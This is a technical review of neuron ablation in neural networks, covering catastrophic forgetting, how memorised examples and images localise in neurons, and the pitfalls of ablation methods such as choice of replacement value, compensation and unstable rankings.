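Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on an old task when a network trains on a new one. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) reported in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that the damage is greatest in the later layers. They trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the other five. Resetting the last few layers to their weights from before the second task restored much of the lost accuracy on the first, while resetting the same number of early layers helped much less. Freezing the earliest layers during the second task hardly affected how well the network learned it.

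Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, traced the damage to individual weights. At each step of training on the new task, they multiplied the change in a weight by the gradient of the old task's loss. Adding up the products gives that weight's share of the forgetting:

increase in old loss ≈ Σ (∂L_old/∂w × change in w)

If the gradient of the old task's loss with respect to a weight is 2 and a training step raises that weight by 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.02. In a small digit classifier, the fully connected layers contributed more to forgetting than the convolutional layers before them. When the new task added new digits to the same output layer, layers closer to the output contributed more.

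A simplified model by Ramasesh and colleagues explains why shared neurons lead to forgetting. Suppose that only the final layer changes during the second task. The effect of training on a new example x′ on the output for an old example x is then proportional to their overlap:

overlap = Σ g(x) × g(x′)

where g is the activity of a neuron before the final layer, and the sum runs over all such neurons. If an old picture produces activities of 2, 1 and 0 in three neurons and a new picture produces 0, 0 and 3, the overlap is zero and the old output doesn't change. If the new picture produces 1, 0 and 3, the overlap is 2 and training on it does change the old output.

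Sharing neurons is harmless if both tasks require the same outputs, since the second task is then just more practice. Forgetting should therefore be worst when tasks are similar enough to share neurons but different enough to need different outputs. Ramasesh and colleagues observed this pattern in experiments.

### Inactive neurons as spare capacity

One way to prevent overwriting is to give each task its own neurons. Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, do this by ranking neurons by their mean activity:

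1. Train the network on the first task, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that leaves many neurons inactive.
2. Measure each neuron's mean activity on that task. Neurons above a threshold count as active and the rest as inactive. The threshold is as high as it can be without accuracy falling by more than a chosen margin.
3. Set every weight that leads from an inactive neuron to an active one to zero.
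4. Freeze the weights between active neurons. Train only the weights that lead into inactive neurons on the next task.
5. Add the newly active neurons to the frozen group and repeat.

After step 3, the active neurons receive signals only from one another, through weights that no longer change, so later training can't alter their outputs for the old task. The new neurons can still receive the old neurons' outputs, so the network can reuse features it has already learned for a new task. PackNet applies the same approach to individual weights instead of whole neurons.

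Forgetting happens only in steps 2 and 3, when the old task loses the small contribution of its least active neurons. Golkar and colleagues tested how much this lowers accuracy on ten versions of a digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. The network had two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, and the margin was 0.05%. Average accuracy was 98.42%, compared with 98.48% for networks trained on one task each. Two methods that only discourage changes to important weights scored 97.0% and 97.2%.

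After all ten tasks, the network was using 18% of the neurons in its first hidden layer and 40% in its second. Each task used another 4% of the second layer, or about 80 neurons, so the layer had room for about 25 tasks. The 96% of the layer that contributed almost nothing to the first task could support about 24 more. The penalty on weights encouraged the network to leave neurons unused, so inactive neurons may not be as dispensable in ordinary networks.

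Harder tasks in a smaller network left much less room for new learning. When a narrow network learned CIFAR-10 and then groups of classes from CIFAR-100, the first task almost filled the first two convolutional layers. With a margin of 1% for accuracy lost on each old task, the network ran out of free neurons after the fourth task, and accuracy on later tasks fell sharply. A margin of 2% left enough free neurons for performance to stay high on all six tasks.

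Spare neurons are most useful in later layers. In a wider network, the first layer added new feature maps only for the first two tasks, the second until the third task, the third until the fifth, and the fourth until the last. This is probably because early features such as edges suit many tasks, while later ones need replacing. Sager and colleagues found that nearly unused neurons speed up learning of a related task, which is consistent with this explanation.

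Recent methods vary the same steps. *ConSense* (2025), which recognises human activity from WiFi signals, freezes the weights of stable neurons and trains the rest. *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026) adds hidden layers when learning stalls, prunes some neurons and freezes stable layers. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) teaches an image generator new concepts by training only neurons selected for each concept. When the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons instead, the generator failed to learn the concepts properly.

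### Dropout and forgetting

Dropout can also reduce forgetting. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) trained networks on an old task and then a new one, with and without dropout. The three pairs of tasks were digits with differently shuffled pixels, reviews of two kinds of product, and product reviews followed by digits. For each pair they tried four activation functions, with 25 random training settings for each combination. Dropout gave the best trade-off between remembering the old task and learning the new one on all three pairs.

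Network size explains some of this benefit. Without dropout, developers often prevented overfitting by keeping a network barely large enough for its first task, which left little capacity for a second. Dropout made larger networks practical. In one search for the best digit classifier, the best network trained with dropout had 56% more parameters than the best one trained without it. But size can't be the whole explanation, because dropout also reduced forgetting on the pair of dissimilar tasks, where the best networks trained with it were usually smaller. These experiments also don't show which neurons store what the network learned from the old task, because dropout removes neurons at random rather than by rank.

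### Neurons that hold memorised examples

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues used mislabelled pictures to measure how many neurons a memorised answer depends on. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong and selected 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures.

For each picture, they used gradients to find the feature map whose removal would most increase the error on that picture while doing little harm to others. They zeroed it and repeated the search until the network's answer changed. To avoid exploiting tiny weaknesses in the network's response to one exact picture, they averaged its answers over five noisy copies.

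Changing the network's answer took an average of 5.1 feature map removals for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled pictures, partly because fewer feature maps were removed. The critical feature maps were spread over many layers in much the same way for both groups, so deleting one layer would not selectively remove what the network had memorised.

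The low count doesn't prove that five neurons store a label, because the network may be less confident about mislabelled pictures, so any damage would change its answer sooner. Removing random feature maps from the same layers would test this explanation.

Maini and colleagues also designed a training method that confines memorisation to chosen neurons. Some neurons stay on for every example, and each example also switches on its own small set of the others. After training, they turn off all the example-specific neurons. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of mislabelled training pictures for which the network reproduced the wrong label from 99.3% to 3.1%, and raised accuracy on new pictures from 79.3% to 82.7%. With ordinary dropout at a similar level, the network still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels.

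Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Many of the pictures the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual, similar to those that Hooker and colleagues found heavily pruned networks misclassifying. The result shows that training can separate memorisation from general skill, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does so. In language models, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the idea of isolating memorisation during training.

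### Memorised images in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a caption. Some captions make the model reproduce a training image almost exactly. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion, a widely used model. They searched the layers through which the caption influences the image and scored each neuron's activity a on a memorised caption:

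z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activity on ordinary captions. A neuron that averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and reaches 2 on a memorised caption has a z of 5. The method switches off neurons with extreme scores, along with some of the most active ones, until the copying stops. It then switches them back on one by one to find out which didn't need to be off.

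Switching off a median of four neurons stopped exact copying. The similarity between the generated and training images fell from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. For 28 captions, switching off a single neuron was enough. Captions that led to copies of only part of an image or its layout needed a median of 21 neurons.

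Switching off up to 750 of these neurons did not noticeably reduce the quality of other images. Neurons that matter greatly for one memorised image can therefore be almost irrelevant to average performance. The same neuron can also affect several memorised images, since two neurons accounted for 17% of the exactly copied images. Language models show a similar overlap. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites tests by Chang and colleagues in which removing the neurons tied to one memorised passage often affected other memorised passages.

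Researchers can also prune the least important components instead of those most closely tied to a memory. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) prunes attention heads, which are larger components than neurons. It removes the heads that contribute least when little noise remains in the image, then fine-tunes the model. The aim is to leave the model with too little capacity to memorise.

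Later work by some of the same researchers showed that switching off the memorisation neurons had hidden the images without erasing them. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, searched for other inputs that would make the pruned model produce a memorised image, working directly with the numbers that represent a caption. They tested both the neuron method and Wanda, a method that prunes individual weights. The table shows the share of memorised images that Stable Diffusion could still reproduce:

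| Treatment | Original captions | Specially found inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons pruned | 20% | 99% |
| Weights pruned | 0% | 72% |

A long enough search could force a model to produce almost any image, so the researchers ran the same search for images that the model had not memorised. The search reproduced almost none of them. Reliably producing an unmemorised image took more than ten times as many steps, so the pruned model must have retained information about the memorised images.

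The two studies are compatible if the deleted neurons connect a caption to a stored image but don't contain the image. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already suggested that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the model carry it out. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that inputs scattered widely across the space of possible captions could produce the same image. These inputs activated different neurons, so a ranking based on one caption would miss many of the neurons that can trigger it.

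Repeating the neuron search with the new inputs and pruning again still left the memorised images recoverable. Pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1% removed them but badly damaged the model's ability to generate other images. Fine-tuning all the weights worked better. The researchers trained the model to respond to the specially found inputs with images similar but not identical to the memorised ones, while continuing to train it on ordinary captions. Afterwards, the same kind of search for inputs recovered only 2% of the memorised images, and the quality of other images did not fall.

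## Testing the ablation method itself

Switching off a few neurons stopped Stable Diffusion from copying training images, but the images remained recoverable. The neurons therefore mattered for producing the images from their captions, but the result does not show that they stored the images. By itself, a drop in performance after ablation shows only that a network did worse on one dataset, by one measure, with certain neurons fixed at certain values. Several studies have varied these choices to find out how much more an ablation can show.

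### The replacement value

An experimenter can ablate a neuron by replacing its output with zero, its mean output, its most common output (the peak), or a resampled output, which is its output on another input drawn at random. If the neuron's output has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected squared error between the original and replacement values is σ² for the mean and σ² + μ² for zero. It is 2σ² for a resampled output, because the original and replacement values vary independently and their variances add. For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, the errors are 9, 10 and 18 respectively.

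Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should use whichever constant does the least damage, and they call this optimal ablation. Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output on the same input with the neuron fixed at a. The optimal value is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where L measures how far the ablated network's prediction is from the intact network's. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. At the true optimum, no replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. The damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

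The comparison used GPT-2-small, an early language model, and sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to name John. It covered attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks rather than single neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much loss as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. If squared error in a component's output determined the damage, the mean would be the best constant. Mean ablation did about three times as much damage as optimal ablation, so the simple formulas above are a poor guide to these components.

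### Damage from the value itself

Replacing a neuron's output removes information about the input, but the new value can also make later layers respond as if the input were a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Optimal ablation minimises spoofing but can't always eliminate it, because every possible value may act as information about the input.

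Suppose a neuron outputs either 2 or 12, equally often, and the next layers compute the distance of that output from 7. The result is 5 in both cases, so the network does not use the difference between the two values. Setting the neuron to its mean of 7 changes the result to 0, and setting it to zero changes the result to 7. Resampling the neuron's output, or fixing it at 2 or 12, leaves the result at 5. Mean ablation would make this neuron look important, but only because it sets the neuron to a value that it never produces.

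Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation to avoid such values. They sort a neuron's outputs into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest one. They expect damage to have two parts, the lost information and the noise added by moving the neuron away from its default value, and only the second part depends on the constant. They tested this on neurons inside attention layers, ablating a random half of them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

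| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (next word) | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large (hidden words) | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

The peak did slightly less damage than the other constants in the two language models. In the image classifier, the differences were smaller than the variation between random choices of neurons. With 90% of neurons ablated, the order reversed in RoBERTa, where accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak. Resampling usually did the most damage, perhaps partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens, model-generated text or random pixels.

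Most of these attention neurons have outputs distributed symmetrically around zero, so the peak and mean of each distribution are close to zero. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so it can't have this symmetry, and the choice of constant that replaces its output may matter more.

### Zero or the mean?

Results differ on whether replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its mean does more damage. Berisha and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found that the mean preserved far more accuracy, while Morcos and colleagues chose zero because the mean did more harm. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but reported that the mean made their classifiers slightly more tolerant of ablation in a few cases.

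Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that replacing values with their means damaged the language model Llama-3.2-3B more than zeroing them did. They replaced 30% of the values in a late hidden state, which are not neurons in the sense used here. Zeroing the values raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.6 to 5.8, from a baseline of 7.0, while using means raised it by 7.4 to 8.8. The means probably came from the news articles and other labelled texts the team had used to record activity. If so, they might suit Wikipedia poorly, because a mean minimises squared error only on the data used to calculate it.

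The answer can also change within a single model. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each of their 46 tasks used pairs of inputs with different correct answers. For example, "the key on the table" should be followed by "is", and "the keys on the table" by "are". They picked the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to one task, then ablated them during another. They mainly used counterfactual ablation, which replaces each neuron's output with its output on the other input in the pair.

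They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with means and zeros. In each cell, the first number is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain, and the second is the drop on tasks from other domains:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
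| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

For language and physical reasoning, setting the neurons' activations to zero did more damage within their own domain than setting them to the mean. For formal and social reasoning, it did less. Counterfactual values did the most damage because they push the model towards the wrong answer. They also depend on the input, so using them is not total ablation by Li and Janson's definition. The neurons mattered more to their own domain with all three replacements, which supports the main finding. However, the measured effect of the language neurons on accuracy was 6, 9 or 20 points, depending on the replacement.

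*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reaches a similar result with a better control. It compares each selected set of neurons with a random set of the same size and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the selected set) / intact accuracy

Necessity measures how much further a model's score drops when the selected neurons are removed than when a random set is removed, as a fraction of its intact score. If a model scores 90% when intact, 81% without the random set and 45% without the selected set, necessity is (81 − 45)/90, or 0.4. Averaged over five models and six tasks, the selected feed-forward neurons had a necessity of 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation. Neurons chosen by a second ranking method averaged 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The two types of ablation can still disagree for a particular model. In two versions of Llama-3.2-3B,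 the necessity of the second method's neurons was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation, but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

### When other neurons take over

A network can be using a neuron even if removing that neuron barely reduces performance. Suppose a signal x is either 0 or 2, equally often. Neuron A outputs x. Neuron B, in a later layer, outputs max(0, x − A), and the network's answer is A + B. In the intact network, A supplies the whole answer and B always outputs 0. If A is removed by setting its output to 0, B outputs x and the answer stays the same.

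| Intervention | Answer when x = 0 | Answer when x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| A set to zero | 0 | 2 |
| A set to its mean, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B set to zero | 0 | 2 |
| A and B set to zero | 0 | 0 |

When neuron B acts as a backup for neuron A, zeroing A changes nothing because B takes over. Setting A to its mean causes an error, because B can add to A's output but can't subtract from it. Backup neurons can therefore make zeroing a neuron look less harmful than setting it to its mean, which might explain some of the disagreement above.

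To measure A's own contribution, an experimenter can zero A while holding B at its normal output of zero. The answer for x = 2 then falls from 2 to 0. This drop is A's direct effect, and the difference between it and the total effect is the amount B compensates. Ordinary redundancy differs from compensation because the remaining neurons don't have to change their behaviour when one is lost.

Language models do compensate in this way. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer in *The Hydra Effect*, a later one made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with parts missing can't be the only cause. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts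 that it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. First, a language model rescales its hidden state to a standard size before producing its prediction, so if removing an attention head makes the hidden state smaller, the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Second, some neurons normally suppress the answer that the head promotes, and they suppress it less once the head is gone. Both studies ablated attention components, so they don't show how often one feed-forward neuron replaces another.

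A small drop can also occur because different inputs rely on different units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests Gemma-2-2B by ablating features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a larger set of mostly inactive values. The task was again to name the right person in a sentence. Ablating the 256 features that ranked highly in at least half of the sentences left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each sentence's own top tenth of features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. The shared features probably represented the sentence template, while the features that selected the name differed between sentences.

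A large drop in performance can also mislead, because it doesn't show that a neuron's information is unique. Suppose two neurons both output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network classifies an image as a cat if their sum exceeds 1.5. Deleting either neuron makes the network misclassify every cat as a dog, although the other still distinguishes cats from dogs perfectly. Doubling the remaining neuron's outgoing weight fixes this, which is why Amjad and colleagues treat identical neurons as redundant. Retraining after pruning can make the same correction automatically.

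### Does the ranking repeat?

If importance is a real property of a neuron, two samples of similar data should rank the neurons in a similar order. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Mishra measured how much ablation raised the loss on the reasoning text, ranked the feed-forward neurons separately on two halves of the data, and compared the rankings:

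| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For groups larger than 100, the correlation stayed above 0.8. Removing a single neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, while a disturbance the size of a rounding error changed it by about 0.0001, so the single-neuron rankings were mostly noise. A group of 100 is still only 0.04% of the model's 250,880 feed-forward neurons.

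The effects of ablating single neurons also did not add up to the effect of ablating the group. Mishra examined 50 groups of 100 neurons. The sum of the single effects was negative in all 50, which would mean that removing the neurons lowers the loss, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of them (90%). The joint effect's median size was about a tenth of the sum's.

Because neurons interact, removing two together can increase the error even when removing either one alone reduces it. Suppose two neurons each add 5 to an output whose correct value is 7. The intact network outputs 10, an error of 3. Without either one of them, it outputs 5, so the error falls to 2 and the removed neuron looks harmful. Without both, it outputs 0, an error of 7. The changes in error from the two single removals sum to −2, but removing both neurons changes the error by +4.

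Interactions are a less certain cause of the reversal in Mishra's experiment. The neuron scores came from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a neuron's output. For single neurons, these estimates failed Mishra's own accuracy check, with a rank correlation of 0.65 against real ablations. The scores also had a negative sum in all 50 groups, which looks like a small systematic error. A bias of −0.00002 per neuron, a fifth of the change from rounding alone, would add up to −0.002 over 100 neurons. Repeating the comparison with real ablations at higher numerical precision would help settle the question.

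Either way, the result is a reason not to rank a large model's neurons from one small sample. It covers one model and one kind of task, and it doesn't rule out exceptional neurons. Four of the units that Qin and colleagues found could together make a language model collapse, an effect far above any rounding error. A typical neuron's effect may be too small to measure even when a few neurons' effects are easy to detect.

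### The measure and the data

Mishra also found, in experiments that ranked attention heads instead of neurons, that the measure of damage can determine which parts look important. One ranking used the loss on the model's written reasoning, and the other used the loss on its final answer. The answer loss was close to zero in the intact model because the reasoning had already stated the answer and the model only had to copy it, so the answer-based ranking had little basis for distinguishing one head from another. With 40 of 336 heads removed, the model was 27.6 points less accurate when the answer-based ranking chose them than when the reasoning-based ranking did. In a second model with 44 heads removed, the difference was 32.2 points.

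Loss can also be better when accuracy is worse. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the answer-based ranking gave accuracy about 20 points lower but a slightly better loss on the reasoning text. Accuracy varied so much between the three runs that the true difference could be zero, so this result only weakly suggests that measuring loss alone can miss damage.

A different limitation of optimal ablation is that Li and Janson's main version compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, not with the correct answers. If removing a shortcut neuron corrected many mistakes, the corrections would count as damage and the neuron would score as important. This measure is reasonable for explaining what a model does, but it would be the wrong one for deciding which neurons help it generalise.

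Rankings that use the same task and measure can still select different neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two gradient-based methods and finds that the sets of neurons they chose for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical sets). Ablating either set caused considerable damage, so passing an ablation test doesn't show that a set is the only important one. Results also depend on the choice of data, because average accuracy can hide severe damage to one class, and on the order of deletion, which can reverse a comparison between networks.

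### Neurons, directions and ranges

A network may represent a feature as a combination of neurons, and ablating those neurons one at a time then fails to isolate the feature. In the earlier example of superposition, neurons P = s + f and Q = s − f both encoded a shortcut s and a reliable cue f, so removing either neuron left the shortcut mixed with the cue in the other.

Removing a direction succeeds. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, written as a vector v of length 1. To ablate it, an experimenter subtracts the part of the activity that lies along it:

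new activity = a − (a · v)v

In this example, a is the list (s + f, s − f) and v gives both neurons equal weight, so the part to subtract is (s, s). This leaves (f, −f), and the network's output, 2P + Q, becomes 2f − f = f. Accuracy is now 90% on both familiar and shifted data, the same as when a single neuron carried the shortcut and the experimenter removed that neuron.

The right direction is hard to find because a layer has infinitely many. Single neurons are also not arbitrary choices, since Zhou and colleagues found that ablating them damaged the worst-affected class more than ablating random directions did.

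Haider and colleagues suggest another alternative, ablating only part of a neuron's range of activity. They found that values in a hidden state often responded to several concepts, each at a different typical level. Their method zeroes a value only when it falls within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for the target concept. In GPT-2, trained to sort articles into 14 categories, zeroing half the values completely lowered accuracy by 81.0 points on the target category and 15.4 on the others. Zeroing them only within the target's range lowered accuracy by 78.2 points on the target category and 1.5 on the others.

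Some of this improvement follows from the method itself, which does not change activity outside the target's range. The method was also much less selective in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66.3 points, compared with 91.2 for complete zeroing. Sparse autoencoder features are also only a partial solution. In the Gemma test, they were about as specific to their tasks as feed-forward neurons. They needed about a tenth as many units, but the units still varied greatly between examples of the same task.

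### Claims that could turn out to be false

Researchers can choose the neurons, the replacement value, the measure and the data, so almost any ablation result could fit a vague claim about what matters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that they should first state a hypothesis that the experiment could refute. They show how to improve one about neurons that respond selectively to a feature:

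1. **Very weak:** such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. **Weak:** if selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. This is testable, but such neurons might exist by chance or have no effect on the output.
3. **Average:** if selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
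4. **Strong:** ablating neurons selective for a feature such as curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The fourth version is better because it includes a rival explanation and predicts a different result for each explanation. The test should still ablate groups of neurons and measure direct effects, because backup neurons could prevent any drop in accuracy even if the network normally uses the curve detectors. It should also specify what value replaces each neuron's activation, since setting the activation to zero can itself cause damage.

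Leavitt and Morcos think their strong hypothesis separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something, so they mainly test necessity. To test sufficiency, an experimenter has to keep the chosen neurons and ablate the others. A neuron can have either property without the other. If either of two redundant neurons can support a skill, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the answer depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is active, both are necessary but neither is sufficient.

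Neither test can show what a network needed to learn, which is why Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training.

### Why ablation is still useful

Despite these problems, ablation has an advantage over methods that only observe activity. A neuron's activity may correlate with the right answer without affecting the network's output. When an experimenter sets the neuron's value and leaves everything else alone, the intervention must have caused any change in the output, although explaining that change is difficult.

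In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the neurons in each layer of AlexNet into 16 equal groups according to their selectivity for a class and their average activity. For each group, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the class from the neurons' activity. They then set the group's activity to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

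Probes worked well on neurons that responded much more to a class than to others, and also on neurons that responded much less. But deleting the neurons that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. Recognition fell sharply mainly when the deleted neurons were both highly selective and highly active, and bookcases dropped nearly 300 places after one such deletion. Deleting the same group also did the most damage in three other image classifiers, although other groups mattered too in two of them. A probe's success in reading a class from a group's activity was therefore poor evidence that the network used that group to recognise the class.

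Zeroing changes the most active neurons most, which weakens this comparison. Some of the damage from ablating the highly active group may come from the replacement value, and repeating the experiment with mean or resampled outputs would show how much. The lack of effect in other groups might also reflect compensation by the remaining neurons. Further ablations can test for both problems, which the probes could not have revealed.

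An ablation supports different conclusions depending on the comparison that accompanies it. The claims in this table apply to a particular trained network, and each needs more than a single drop in performance:

| Conclusion | Evidence that supports it | Controls it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Needed on these data" | Ablating the neurons lowers a stated measure of performance more than ablating random neurons does. | Several random sets of the same size from the same layers; at least two replacement values; a second sample of data; results for each class as well as the average |
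| "Sufficient" | Performance survives when the experimenter keeps these neurons and ablates the others. | Random sets of the same size kept in the same way; at least two replacement values for the ablated neurons; tests on all classes, so that a network giving one constant answer can't pass |
| "Carries robustness" | Ablation lowers accuracy on noisy or shifted inputs by more than its effect on clean accuracy would predict. | Comparison sets that do equal damage to clean accuracy; both accuracies as well as the noise gap; several kinds of noise or shift; no retraining before the test |
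| "Encodes this feature" | The neurons' activity tracks the feature on new inputs, and changing that activity alters behaviour that depends on the feature. | Inputs that vary the feature separately from anything that usually accompanies it; tests on unrelated features; comparison with other neurons and with directions; a check for compensation if the effect is small |
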